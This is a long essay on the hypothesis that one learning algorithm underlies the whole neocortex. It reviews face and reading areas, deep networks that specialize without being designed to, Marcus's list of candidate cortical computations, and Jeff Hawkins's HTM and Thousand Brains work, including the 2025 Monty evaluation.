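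These tests show what a region responds to, but much less about what it computes. Kanwisher herself lists the FFA's computations as an open question. Macaque visual cortex contains several face-selective patches, and *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) describes a continuing dispute between two theories about them. According to one, the cortex first checks whether an image is a face and, if so, passes it to machinery that handles only faces. According to the other, the cortex processes every kind of object in the same way.

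A region can be very selective even if the second theory is right. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, another 2026 paper, reports on artificial networks trained only to reproduce the responses of particular visual areas. The network trained on FFA responses distinguished faces better than the networks trained on other areas. Yet each network is a filter that can be applied to any image, and it responds strongly to some images and weakly to others.

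### How the regions get their places

Reading is useful for studying where specialized regions come from, because researchers can scan a child before and after the skill appears. In 2016 Zeynep Saygin, Kanwisher and colleagues reported on 14 children who couldn't read at five and could at eight. At eight, all of them had a region that responded more to words than to drawings of objects. At five, the same patch of cortex had responded no more to letters than to faces or made-up letters, though a nearby region was already selective for faces. In eight other children, who could read at five, the scans showed a preference for letters at that age, so they would probably have detected one in the non-readers if it had existed.

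Eleven of the non-readers had also had a diffusion scan at five. Diffusion scans track how water moves along nerve fibres, which researchers use to estimate which regions the fibres connect. Saygin's group described each voxel by its estimated connections to the rest of the brain. Using data from ten of the children, they fitted a model to predict a voxel's response to words at eight from its connections at five. They then used the model to predict the eleventh child's responses, and repeated this with each child left out in turn.

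Predictions from each child's own connections at five matched that child's responses at eight with a score of 0.47, on a scale close to an ordinary correlation. Predictions from the average of the other children's responses at eight scored only 0.26. The predicted reading area was on average 1.3 millimetres from the real one. The reading area had stronger connections to parts of the left temporal and frontal lobes than the face region did.

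A five-year-old has already heard a great deal of speech and seen some print, so these connections needn't be innate. *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area* (Li, Osher and colleagues, 2020) therefore looked at babies in their first week. Activity in the future reading area was already more strongly correlated with activity in the language regions than activity in neighbouring visual areas was. However, *Connectivity of the Human Number Form Area* found that the reading area's distinctive link with Broca's area emerged at about six, when formal reading lessons begin, and grew stronger until the age of 20. Its links with language areas further back in the brain didn't change with age. Some of the reading area's connections therefore seem to exist before children learn to read, while others seem to develop with practice.

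*A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2017) found that the visual areas of newborn macaques already contain maps of the visual field and form a hierarchy like the adult one. The maps extend into the inferior temporal cortex, where face and scene regions appear only later. *Retinotopic Organization of Scene Areas in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2017) found that scene regions lie in maps of the edges of the visual field.

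Experience then produces specialized regions within the early maps. Livingstone's laboratory also raised monkeys that never saw a face, and they developed regions for hands but none for faces. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a 2024 review, concludes that experience is both necessary and sufficient for such regions to form but can't explain why they form in the same places. It attributes their locations to the early maps. Monkeys that intensively study even entirely unnatural images develop a region for them in a predictable location, as people do for writing.

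The maps suggest how one learning rule could produce a face area and a place area in the same positions in every brain. People and monkeys look straight at faces, so faces mostly land on the centre of the retina, while the walls and floor of a room mostly land on the periphery. Suppose one patch of cortex receives signals from the centre and another from the periphery, and both follow a rule that tunes them to whatever they receive most often. The first patch will become better at faces and the second at places. If every newborn has the same map, these areas will form in the same positions each time, although neither patch contains anything designed for faces or places.

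Reading fits the same account. *The reading brain*, a 2026 review, places the reading area where detailed signals from the centre of gaze meet pathways to the language regions. A learner connecting printed shapes with words would have both kinds of signal available there.

Fixed input wiring and a built-in face mechanism would therefore both produce a stable location, so the stability doesn't show which one is responsible. The results from monkeys that never saw a face are evidence against a fully formed mechanism, but not against one that needs to see faces before it starts to develop. Findings in people born blind complicate the explanation based on maps, because some of the usual layout for animals and artefacts appears in them too. Maps of gaze could still contribute if the connections that carry them survive without sight, as they partly do in people born without eyes.

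### A trained network that divided its own work

Artificial neural networks can become specialized without a specialized learning rule. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained some networks to name objects, some to identify individual faces, and some to do both. Networks trained on only one task did poorly on the other. The networks trained on both tasks learned with a single error-correcting rule, and their design reserved no units for faces.

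Dobs and colleagues then simulated brain damage by removing units from the networks. Removing the units that mattered most for faces impaired face recognition far more than object recognition, and removing those that mattered most for objects had the opposite effect. The networks used the same early stages of processing for both tasks and separated them in the later stages. Other visual categories also separated, to varying degrees. In MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, Kanwisher says that the brain has a separate system for faces because "that is what an optimized solution looks like".

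Networks can also resemble people in the mistakes they make. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, studied the tendency to see faces in objects such as plug sockets. They compared networks with people's behaviour and brain recordings, and found the human pattern in networks trained to recognize both faces and objects.

This shows that specialization is compatible with the one-algorithm hypothesis. If Kanwisher's laboratory had scanned such a network, it would have found units selective for faces, and lesions would have confirmed that face recognition depended on them, even though the network had no separate algorithm for faces. Selectivity therefore doesn't prove that a cortical region uses its own learning algorithm.

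Some of the network's division between faces and objects may come from the tasks people chose for it, which required the identity of each face but only the category of each object. The network also learned from images that people had labelled, whereas babies learn to recognize faces without thousands of labelled examples. It's uncertain whether the cortex has anything like the network's error-correcting rule. Because faces and objects are both visual, a network that separates them provides little reason to think that the same rule would produce a motor area or a language area.

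The network also lacks a cortical sheet, so it can't explain why face cells cluster in one spot. Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2021) addressed this with a model whose units lie on a sheet and whose connections have to stay short. Units that responded to similar stimuli formed clusters, again without any rule specific to faces.

Clustering alone does not determine where each cluster will be. Tamura (2024), in *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, built networks with several parallel pathways and random starting connections. In most of them, training separated colour and shape into different pathways. Since the pathways started out much alike, which one came to process colour was presumably a matter of chance. In a brain, inherited wiring could make the outcome the same every time, and the early maps seem to provide that consistency.

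### Ten computations and one circuit

A face area and a place area might easily share an algorithm, since both recognize things by sight. Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Tom Dean raised a harder problem in a short article for *Science*. Two years earlier, Dean had given the single-algorithm hypothesis a qualified yes. Now Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *The atoms of neural computation*, asked whether the search for a single cortical circuit was misguided. They pointed out that after almost four decades neuroscientists still didn't agree on what the circuit was or what it did. (Marblestone's emphasis later shifted, and he co-wrote *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016), which suggests that brain areas may learn by optimizing different goals.)

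They propose instead that the cortex is made of varied building blocks, somewhat like the basic instructions of a microprocessor. A companion piece, *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (Marcus, Marblestone and Dean, 2014), lists ten candidate computations and where each might take place.

| Computation | What it involves | Suggested location |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid classification | recognizing something at a glance | visual system |
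| Complex pattern recognition | following patterns across space and time | sensory areas |
| Efficient coding | learning to describe inputs economically | sensory and other systems |
| Working memory | holding information for a short time | prefrontal cortex |
| Decision making | choosing between actions | prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia |
| Routing | sending signals where they are needed | many areas |
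| Gain control | scaling a response to the surrounding activity | many areas |
| Sequencing | putting events in order | language, motor and prefrontal areas |
| Transforming variables | for example, turning a seen position into a reach | motor and higher areas |
| Variable binding | linking a role to whatever fills it | higher areas, prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia |

Marcus and colleagues call their list of computations a preliminary guess and are more committed to the general approach than to the entries. They say routing and gain control are common to many areas, so a shared circuit could include both. The list challenges uniformity mainly where it assigns a computation to one part of the cortex.

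Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety and was then teaching himself neuroscience, answered all ten items in a 2020 blog post. He has since added a warning that the post contains "a number of mistakes and confusions" and that he keeps it online only for historical interest. The post is still useful as a detailed attempt to show how one algorithm could do everything on the list.

Byrnes proposed that the cortex builds many small generative models that each predict that certain inputs or other models will be active. Models that don't contradict each other can combine, so models of "purple" and "jar" can form a model of a purple jar. The cortex searches for combinations that predict its inputs well and serve the person's goals. Byrnes allowed for an inherited plan of large-scale connections and for settings that vary between areas.

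When someone holds a phone number in working memory, neurons have to stay active after the sound of it has stopped. Marcus and colleagues suggest that networks in the prefrontal cortex do this by settling into stable patterns of activity called attractors, which can hold steady, whereas activity in a simple feedback loop eventually fades. For example, a unit might switch on when its total input is above 0.5 and feed its output back to itself with strength *w*. A brief outside signal turns it on, setting its activity to 1. If *w* is 0.8, the unit then receives 0.8 from itself and stays on until something inhibits it. If *w* is 0.3, it receives too little and switches off as soon as the signal ends.

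The same unit can therefore act as a memory or a relay, depending on one number. In a talk that year, *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, Marcus (2014) conceded that relatively minor changes to a single model's parameters can produce different kinds of behaviour, and he counted this among the reasons to take the uniform view seriously.

Byrnes suggested something even simpler, that active models fade gradually when they fall out of use, though he said he hadn't really looked into it. Fading could account for a memory that lasts a moment, but a person can also hold one number in mind while ignoring others and then replace it on purpose, which requires control over what enters the memory and when. The proposals that Marcus and colleagues collected give much of this control to the basal ganglia, which Byrnes also relied on to explain decisions. Placing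 some of the control outside the cortex preserves the claim that the cortex itself is uniform.

**Variable binding.** "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words, so to tell them apart the brain has to link each animal to its role, using a method that works for any animal. In one proposal, a pattern of activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex acts as a pointer to the place where information about the animal in that role is stored. In another, patterns of activity are lists of numbers, and the brain links the pattern for a role to the pattern for an animal by a kind of multiplication.

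In a simplified version of the second proposal, "subject" is (1, −1, 1, −1) and "dog" is (1, 1, −1, −1). Multiplying them place by place gives (1, −1, −1, 1), which stands for "dog as subject". Multiplying that by "subject" again gives (1, 1, −1, −1), which is "dog". The same connections work if "cat" replaces "dog". Marcus and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether the brain has the precise wiring that such schemes need.

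Marcus used an example to explain why he doubted that ordinary neural networks could manage without such machinery. A network is trained to copy binary numbers, but only on even ones, which all end in 0, so its output unit for the last digit learns to stay off. Given 1011, the network outputs 1010, whereas a person who had seen a few of the examples would guess that the rule was to copy the number.

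Byrnes gave the example "You jump". In his account, the model for "you" predicts that a noun model is active, the model for "jump" predicts a verb, and another model predicts a noun followed by a verb, with the noun as subject. Together they form a model of the sentence. This sentence has only one noun, but in the sentence about the dog and the cat, both animals activate the noun model, so the cortex needs a way to distinguish the two uses. Byrnes thought that every part of the cortex can learn sequences, so word order might distinguish them. But then his algorithm already includes the ability to put any noun into a position, which is most of what Marcus was asking him to explain.

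The argument from AI in *The atoms of neural computation* is weaker now than when it was published. In 2014, the paper could fairly say that deep learning had made little progress in reasoning and understanding language. Language models have since become good at both, and each learns almost everything with one general training method. So a fairly uniform learner can acquire much of what Marcus thought it couldn't. But these models train on vastly more text than any child hears, and they may handle roles and fillers differently from the cortex.

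### Telling two algorithms from two sets of circumstances

In the talk, Marcus said he would mostly treat the claims of one circuit and one learning rule together, but his case is stronger against one circuit. A single rule could train two areas to perform different operations on the list by learning from different signals, just as one rule produced both face units and object units in Dobs's network. Marcus also accepted that the diversity of the cortex doesn't rule out a single, very complicated circuit.

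Some of the differences he and his colleagues cite look like different settings of the same mechanism. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex weaken briefly when signals arrive in quick succession, but some in the frontal cortex strengthen, which may help to sustain activity there. Modellers commonly describe both effects with the same equations, using different parameter values. The differences in cell types and gene activity are harder to classify.

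Marcus and colleagues do describe one difference that would be more than a setting. Cells in one area might form synapses only with partners that carry a matching molecular tag, while similar-looking cells in another area adjust their synapses according to which neurons are active together. Researchers could test this by scrambling neural activity in both areas of a young animal's cortex. Only the circuit that relied on tags would form normally. Even then, the difference might be confined to the initial wiring. It would count against a single learning algorithm only if it affected later learning, for example if cells in one area kept connecting by tag when experience favoured other connections.

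Variable binding could be used to test what cortical areas can learn. Researchers could send the same artificial signals into two areas, give both the same training, and then present new signals. If one area applied the learned rule to the new signals and the other responded correctly only to close copies of the old ones, different inputs couldn't explain the gap. The researchers would then have to vary plausible settings, such as the strength of the feedback within each area, to see whether the second area could catch up. They would also have to allow for the basal ganglia, since a prefrontal area might do better only because of its loops through them. The inferior temporal cortex also has such loops, so comparing the prefrontal area with it would be fairer than comparing it with V1.

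## Jeff Hawkins's attempt to build the cortical algorithm

Evidence from lesions, scans and rewired animals bears mostly on whether cortical areas share a learning algorithm. A serious attempt to find such an algorithm is a better guide to whether people could. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, has been trying since the early 2000s. He founded a research institute for theoretical neuroscience in 2002 and the company Numenta in 2005. If researchers can work out the algorithm by studying the cortex, a team that tries for two decades should make progress.

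### From a common module to a theory of prediction

Mountcastle had argued that cortical modules probably all do similar processing, but he left open what that processing was. In *On Intelligence* (2004), written with the science journalist Sandra Blakeslee, Hawkins proposed that every region of the cortex memorizes sequences of patterns and uses them to predict what will come next.

When a familiar song plays, a low region of the cortex receives one note after another and, after a few, matches them to a stored sequence. It then sends a constant signal upwards, in effect the name of the tune, for as long as the notes keep matching. The region above receives names instead of notes, so it can learn slower sequences, such as the order of verses and choruses. Predictions travel back down. If a note is wrong, the low region sends up the details as well as the name, and a higher region has to find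 another interpretation.

Hawkins assigned these steps to the cortical layers. In his scheme, input arrives in layer 4, predictions from higher regions arrive through layer 1, and cells in layers 2 and 3 compare the two. This is much more specific than Mountcastle's claim, so it could more easily be wrong. For example, the scheme would need changes in frontal areas with little or no layer 4, as would the canonical microcircuit.

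The book lists eleven testable predictions. Hawkins expected researchers to find cells in every cortical area that fire in anticipation of an event, "name cells" that stay active throughout a familiar sequence, and "exception cells" that fire only when a prediction fails. Anticipatory cells would support the general idea that the cortex predicts its input, but not Hawkins's algorithm in particular, because they would also be expected under predictive coding.

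Hawkins, unlike Mountcastle, is also interested in machines. In *Jeff Hawkins*, a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says that studying the brain is the fastest way to build intelligent machines. He describes vision, language and engineering as "really all the same problem", and expects that anyone who works out what the common circuit does will understand all of them. He also says that if you attached the optic nerve to a different part of the cortex, that part would become a visual region. The ferret experiments support a weaker version of this claim, since the rewired auditory cortex had disorderly maps and the animals saw less sharply with it.

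In the same interview, however, he calls the repeated circuit very complex. He is optimistic because the repetition leaves only one circuit to understand, instead of a different one for each ability. So he is committed to the claims that there is one algorithm and that it can be discovered, but much less to the claim that it is compact.

The programme also does not require cortical areas to be identical. In *How homogeneous is the neocortex?*, a thread on Numenta's forum, one commenter points out that Mountcastle knew about regional variations. The commenter's example is the extra layers in primate V1. Other mammals see without these layers, so the commenter treats them as a refinement of a visual system that works on shared principles.

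### Sparse patterns and predicting cells

Numenta called its version of the theory hierarchical temporal memory (HTM). *Toward a Universal Cortical Algorithm* (2014) describes HTM as a family of learning models meant to specify the common cortical algorithm precisely, using both anatomy and the tasks the cortex has to perform. Hawkins and Numenta co-founder Dileep George published the first of these models in 2005. It was a network of regions that exchanged probabilities. Around 2010 Numenta replaced it with a model built from simulated neurons, which is what people now usually mean by HTM.

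Hawkins and Ahmad (2015), in *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses*, ask why a pyramidal cell has thousands of excitatory synapses when most are so far from the cell body that a signal at any one of them has little effect. An ordinary artificial neuron adds up all its inputs, but in HTM, a neuron's dendrites consist of many short segments that each detect their own pattern. A segment responds only if enough of its synapses receive signals at the same moment.

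This works because the patterns are sparse, meaning that only a small fraction of the cells are active at any time. Take a layer of 2,048 cells in which 40 are active, and a segment with synapses from 20 of the 2,048. Suppose the segment responds when at least 10 of those 20 cells are active. The chance that it responds to a random pattern is

$$P=\sum_{k=10}^{20}\frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{2028}{40-k}}{\binom{2048}{40}}\approx 3.9\times 10^{-13}$$

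The bottom of the fraction counts all the ways to choose 40 active cells from 2,048, and the top counts those that include exactly *k* of the segment's 20. A random pattern would include only 0.4 of them on average, so the chance of reaching ten is about 4 in 10 trillion. A neuron with 4,000 synapses could have 200 such segments and would still almost never respond by accident.

The threshold also lets the segment tolerate noise. All 20 of its cells belong to the pattern it detects, and it will still recognize that pattern if half of them fail to fire. Lowering the threshold to 5 would let it tolerate more noise, but would raise the chance of a false response to about 1 in 36,000, which is far too high for a network with many thousands of cells. The calculation assumes random patterns. Real inputs resemble one another, so their patterns share cells and false responses would be more common.

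When a segment recognizes its pattern, the neuron enters a predictive state without firing. Its voltage rises slightly, so it is ready to fire sooner than its neighbours. HTM arranges its cells in minicolumns, and all the cells in a minicolumn respond to the same input. If one of them is in the predictive state when an input arrives, it fires first and inhibits the others. If none is, they all fire together, which signals that the input was unexpected.

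This is how the network keeps track of context. *Enhancing Biologically Inspired Hierarchical Temporal Memory with Hardware-Accelerated Reflex Memory* (2025) illustrates this with the sentence "boys eat many cakes". Before learning, every cell in the minicolumns for "many" fires when that word arrives. Afterwards, only the cells that represent "many" in this sentence fire. If the network also learns "cows eat many plants", other cells in the same minicolumns come to represent "many" in that sentence. The network can therefore predict "cakes" in one case and "plants" in the other, even though "eat many" precedes both.

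Learning changes a number attached to each possible synapse, called its permanence. A synapse works only if its permanence is above a threshold. When a cell correctly predicts an input, the network raises the permanence of synapses from recently active cells on the segment that made the prediction, and lowers the permanence of the segment's other synapses. When no cell predicted the input, the network picks one cell in each minicolumn the input activates and gives it synapses from the cells that were active a moment before, so that it can predict the input next time. When a cell predicts an input that doesn't arrive, the permanence of the synapses responsible falls slightly.

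*Neuromorphic Architecture for the Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (2018) describes a hardware design for HTM in which permanences began at 126 or 127 and a segment could take part in prediction once it had synapses with permanences above 128. Because the starting values were just below this threshold, the network started predicting after a couple of passes through a five-number sequence.

HTM's full learning rule is a kind of Hebbian learning and can be described in a few paragraphs. This makes HTM one of the few concrete proposals for a compact cortical learner.

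Hawkins and Ahmad propose that this sequence memory is universal in the neocortex and that the cortical layers use variations of it for different purposes. They argue that excitatory neurons are similar across the cortex and that sequences are important in perception and behaviour. The first reason is weaker than it sounds, since Tasic's group found most types of excitatory neuron mainly in one of the two areas they compared. But the proposal requires only that dendrites detect patterns in the same way, which could be true even if the neurons differ greatly in which genes are active.

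The theory could also explain one difference between cortical areas. Hawkins and Ahmad calculate that the number of sequences a network can store rises in proportion to the number of synapses on each neuron. Prefrontal cells have many more spines than cells in V1, so on this theory they would run the same algorithm with a larger memory.

### How well the sequence memory performed

In *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model* (2015), Numenta compared HTM with other methods, including ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method, and the long short-term memory network (LSTM), then the usual neural network for sequences. The tests used artificial sequences and real data that arrived as a continuous stream. HTM was about as accurate as the best of the other methods. It also made several predictions at once when a sequence could continue in more than one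 way, and it could keep learning as the data changed.

That same year, Numenta published a benchmark for spotting anomalies in streams of data, such as a sudden change in a server's workload. Numenta's own detector scored best of those it tested.

These are respectable results for such an unusual design, though both comparisons came from the company that built the system. The larger problem is that predicting the next number in a stream is a small part of what the cortex does, and older methods that nobody regards as cortical algorithms did it about as well. HTM didn't come close to the best neural networks of the time at recognizing objects in photographs or understanding sentences. If it were the algorithm behind vision and language, we would expect it to have done well on at least one of these.

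### Dileep George and Vicarious

George left Numenta in 2010 and co-founded Vicarious, another company that hoped to build general AI using ideas from the cortex. In 2017 he and his colleagues published the company's best-known result, a vision model called the recursive cortical network, in *Science*. The model could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to keep out automated programs. It solved about two-thirds of those from Google's reCAPTCHA after training on far fewer examples than comparable neural networks needed.

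The model borrowed specific features of the visual cortex. It represented an object's outline separately from its surface, which let it recognize a letter in any colour or texture. Sideways connections kept neighbouring pieces of an outline lined up. Signals from higher levels helped the model assign strokes to the right letter when letters overlapped.

On images, this was a clearer success than HTM had managed. It suggests that studying one cortical area can give an engineer useful ideas. But the separation of outlines from surfaces is knowledge about vision, and it's hard to see how it would help with speech or planning. The more a model gains from such details, the less evidence its success provides for an algorithm that every area shares. By 2022, Vicarious worked mainly on robotics. Alphabet bought the company that year, and George moved to DeepMind.

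### A model of the whole object in every column

Hawkins's ideas changed in 2016, when he was thinking about a finger touching a coffee cup. A person can usually predict what the finger will feel after it moves, which requires the brain to know where on the cup it will land. The sequence memory had no good way to represent that location, because a finger can explore a cup in any order.

Hawkins concluded that the cortex stores each feature together with its location in a reference frame, a coordinate system attached to the object. A model of a cup would record a rim at one location and a handle at another. The best evidence for a similar mechanism comes from the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Grid cells there fire at regularly spaced places as a rat walks about, and they appear to track the rat's position from its own movements. Hawkins suggests that every column of the neocortex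 evolved a copy of this mechanism, which maps objects as well as places.

According to the Thousand Brains Project's *FAQ*, layer 4 of a column receives the feature that the finger or eye is sensing. Layer 6 tracks the location as the sensor moves. Layer 3 combines features and locations over several movements to identify an object, and its activity then stays the same while the features keep changing. On this account, a single column in touch cortex can learn a whole cup, although it receives signals from only one small patch of skin.

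Hawkins called this the Thousand Brains theory because many columns receive input from touching or seeing a cup, and each has its own model of it. The columns agree on what the object is through what he calls voting. If the evidence in one column fits a cup or a bowl, and the evidence in another fits a cup or a can, the cup is the only object that fits both. A person needs several touches to identify an object with one finger, but may need only one grasp with the whole hand.

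This was a considerable change from the 2004 theory, in which low regions dealt with simple features and whole objects appeared only near the top of the hierarchy. In the Thousand Brains Project's *Hierarchy or Heterarchy?* (2025), a member of Hawkins's team writes that the brain doesn't model objects in a strict hierarchy and several levels learn the same object in different amounts of detail. Even the lowest level could have its own model of a stapler. Higher levels still matter for objects made of other objects, such as a car with wheels and seats.

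The theory's boldest consequence concerns V1, which most neuroscientists think extracts simple features such as the tilt of a line. Hawkins and his colleagues argue that these features are only the input to a V1 column, and that its upper layers represent much larger "whole objects", though they admit that nobody knows what these would be. Hubel and Wiesel's recordings pose a problem for this view, because cells above and below one another in V1 tend to prefer the same tilt, in the upper layers as well as in layer 4. But most of those recordings came from anesthetized animals looking at simple shapes, and the theory is hard to test on an animal that can't move its eyes to explore an object.

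The theory also depends on the column being a semi-independent unit, but anatomists who looked for a repeating block with clear edges never found one. The theory might work without clear edges, since overlapping groups of cells could in principle learn models and vote on them. Hawkins would then have to specify which cells share a model, and the known anatomy doesn't show this.

Hawkins extends the idea from objects to everything people know. In the interview he says that every word has its own reference frame, and that a mathematician moves through a space of ideas from axioms to a conjecture much as a finger moves from the side of a cup to its rim. This part of the theory has the least evidence. The FAQ cites research in which grid cells in the hippocampal region seemed to encode an abstract space of an object's properties. It argues that the neocortex probably does the same, but that the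 effect would be harder to measure there because the neocortex learns more slowly. That could explain why evidence from the neocortex is missing, but it doesn't show that the neocortex works this way.

### Monty

In 2021 Hawkins's group began building a system on these principles and named it Monty, after Mountcastle. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes the wider plan to build a new kind of AI that learns by moving and sensing. In January 2025 Numenta turned the project into an independent non-profit under Viviane Clay, with seven full-time employees. Numenta announced that it would focus on using its neuroscience research to improve deep learning.

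Monty has three kinds of component. A sensor module turns raw data from a small patch of a surface into a short message. A learning module, which corresponds to a cortical column, builds models of objects from these messages. A motor system moves the sensor. For vision, each message gives the location of the point at the centre of the patch, along with the direction the surface faces, its curvature and its colour at that point.

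An object model is a list of such points in the object's own coordinates. To learn a mug, Monty moves its sensor over the mug and adds points to the list, needing only one exposure to each point.

Recognition is a search among hypotheses. After the first observation, the learning module lists the objects it knows, the places on them where the sensor might be, and the ways the object might be turned. It then moves the sensor and updates every hypothesis:

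$$x_{t} = x_{t-1} + R^{-1}v_{t}$$

Here *v* is the sensor's movement, *R* is the supposed rotation of the object, and *x* is the supposed location on it. If the sensor moves four centimetres straight up, it ends up four centimetres nearer the rim if the mug is upright, but four centimetres across the mug if it is lying on its side. The two hypotheses about the mug's rotation therefore lead to different predictions about what the sensor will find.

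Each hypothesis has a score, which rises when the new observation matches the stored point nearest to the supposed location. A mismatch in shape lowers the score but a mismatch in colour doesn't, so Monty can still recognise a mug in an unfamiliar colour. Monty stops when the best hypothesis is far enough ahead of the rest, or after a fixed number of steps. If two hypotheses have close scores, it can also calculate where the two objects differ most and move the sensor there. To tell a mug from a soup can, it would move the sensor to where the mug's handle should be.

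Learning modules vote by sending one another their hypotheses. A module first adjusts each location for the distance between its own sensor and the other module's. When one module senses a handle and another a rim, their votes for a mug agree only if the handle and rim are in the right places relative to each other.

None of this uses HTM. Monty also leaves out sparse patterns, grid cells and active dendrites. The Thousand Brains Project says it wanted a first version that was easy to understand and debug, and that it may add such elements later if they bring a clear advantage. That is sensible engineering, but it means Monty's results can't confirm the theory of neurons that Numenta spent most of its first decade developing.

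### The 2025 evaluation

Leadholm, Clay and colleagues published the first measurements of Monty's abilities in *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025). They used 77 household objects, including cutlery, cups and boxes, in a simulator that provided colour and depth. They trained Monty on each object in 14 rotations, then tested whether it could identify an object and its orientation.

| Test condition | Objects named correctly | Median error in rotation |
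|---|---|---|
| Rotations from training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noise added to the sensors | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new rotations | 88.1% | 6° |
| Noise, new rotations and every surface blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The result in the last row is the most impressive, because Monty's training included no noise and no blue versions of these objects. It supports the claim that Monty recognizes objects mainly by their shape.

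Adding learning modules reduced the number of steps Monty needed, with little change in accuracy. The policy of moving to the most informative place helped less. With a finger-like sensor that already followed edges and curves, the policy raised accuracy from 95.6 to 96.4 per cent and cut the median number of steps from 30 to 28.

For comparison, Leadholm and colleagues trained vision transformers, neural networks that divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. After one view of each object, Monty identified about half the objects correctly, while a transformer trained from scratch identified about 30 per cent. Guessing would give 1.3 per cent. After eight views, Monty reached 88 per cent. A transformer already trained on 14 million other images identified objects as well as Monty did but estimated their rotation less accurately.

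Monty did best when it had to learn the objects one at a time. It kept nearly all its accuracy as the number of objects grew to 77, whereas the transformer lost what it had learned about earlier objects each time it trained on a new one. This follows quite directly from the design, because Monty starts a new list for each object and leaves the old ones alone, while training a transformer changes weights that all the objects share. Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that Monty's memory grows as it learns, but note that it ended with about 4 million stored numbers, compared with 86 million in the transformer.

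They also calculate that the pretrained transformer took about 528 million times as much computation to train as Monty did. Nearly all of that was pretraining, which used 14 million images 90 times each. The later training on household objects used only 1,078 images 25 times each, so without pretraining the ratio falls to roughly 11,000, which is still a very large advantage for Monty. But a transformer needs to be pretrained only once to be used for many tasks, and Monty can't yet do any of the others.

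The Thousand Brains Project announced the paper to its followers in a *Major Milestone Alert*, which said that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers" and is eight orders of magnitude more efficient. Leadholm and colleagues are more careful in the paper itself, where they say their main purpose isn't to show that the present Monty is superior to all other learning systems.

The comparison had other limits. To match Monty's training data, Leadholm and colleagues didn't give the transformers altered copies of the images, which engineers normally use when they have few examples. Monty was also restricted, because in most of these comparisons it had to view each object from one side. More seriously, the researchers compared Monty only with transformers, which have to learn from data that the world has three dimensions, whereas Monty's programmers built in three-dimensional coordinates and the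 mathematics of rotation. Robotics researchers have methods with similar built-in knowledge, and a comparison with those would have shown how much the Thousand Brains design adds.

In these tests Monty also learned under supervision, receiving the correct name and rotation of every training object. In Hawkins's theory, the cortex learns mostly without such help. The objects were rigid and appeared alone. The computation needed to recognize an object grows in proportion to the number of objects Monty knows.

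The main limitation of Monty's results as evidence for the one-algorithm hypothesis is that every test involved recognizing solid objects. The results show that coordinates help a machine learn the shapes of household objects quickly, which few people would have doubted. It would be good evidence for a common algorithm if the same learning module could learn the sounds of a language or the rules of a game with only its inputs changed. Voting between touch and vision should be possible in theory, because modules send messages in the same format whatever the sense, but Leadholm and colleagues left that for later.

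### Monty in 2026

In the Thousand Brains Project's *2026 and Beyond* (2025), Hawkins set three goals for 2026: a larger community, a platform that others can use, and new capabilities. The project's *Q2 Roadmap and Q1 Review* (2026) lists 197 changes merged into Monty's code in the first quarter and a working prototype that connects Monty to MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. The team also integrated burst sampling, a technique meant to help with scenes that contain several objects, and finalized the code repository for its ultrasound work.

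The team was still improving how Monty handles compositional objects, which are objects made of other objects. In the 2019 interview, Hawkins had used the Numenta logo on his coffee cup as an example. He said that the logo has its own reference frame, which the brain attaches to a place on the cup, and that the group had already published an account of how neurons could do this. In January 2026, the Thousand Brains Project recorded *Brainstorming How to Demonstrate Benefits of Compositional Models* (2026), in which the team discussed how to show that such models are useful and whether to write a paper on the subject or spend the time on further development.

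### Explanations for the modest results

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, commented on HTM while answering questions on Reddit in 2014. He thought that Hawkins had the right intuition and that future AI systems would be hierarchical and deal with time. But in his opinion Hawkins and George had greatly underestimated how hard it is to turn such ideas into working systems. In his view, HTM also lacked a sound mathematical basis, such as a quantity that the learning rule could be shown to minimize. As far as he could tell, HTM hadn't come close to the best results on any serious task.

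If LeCun is right, the hard part is turning the principle into a working machine. Many designs fit the principle that the cortex predicts its input, and most of them don't work. The history of Hawkins's programme supports this. He proposed first that regions exchange probabilities, then that cells remember sequences, then that columns map objects, and all three proposals were meant to describe the same tissue. Some ideas survived each change, especially prediction and the common circuit. But if the anatomy determined the algorithm, one would expect the later versions to refine the earlier ones, and Monty leaves out most of the earlier work.

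Gary Marcus's view of the cortex as a patchwork suggests a different explanation for Numenta's slow progress, that there is no single algorithm to find. But progress could be just as slow if a single algorithm existed and was very hard to find, so Numenta's record is stronger evidence about the difficulty of the search than about the one-algorithm hypothesis.

The podcast's host, Lex Fridman, mentions another common criticism, that Hawkins's models lack a body of empirical evidence. Hawkins thinks that neuroscience already has an enormous amount of evidence but lacks theory. He compares the field to a science before its first paradigm, full of correct measurements that nobody has fitted together. He says that very few laboratories work on the problem, that his own had a breakthrough about three years earlier, and that what remains "just takes time and effort". He concedes that most people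 would disagree. His description of the field is fair, but a theory that fits existing measurements must also predict new ones, and the most important prediction, that V1 represents whole objects, is still too vague to test.

In response to the success of deep learning, the Thousand Brains Project argues that the method rests on assumptions inconsistent with how the brain works. It says that deep learning networks need far more data than people do, forget old skills when they learn new ones, and have only a limited grasp of how objects are structured. The team says it made most of its conceptual progress when it set deep learning aside. It might use deep learning later for jobs it attributes to structures below the cortex, such as fine control of movement, but only if nothing else works. These differences from human learning are real, but it doesn't follow that copying the cortex is the way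 to remove them.

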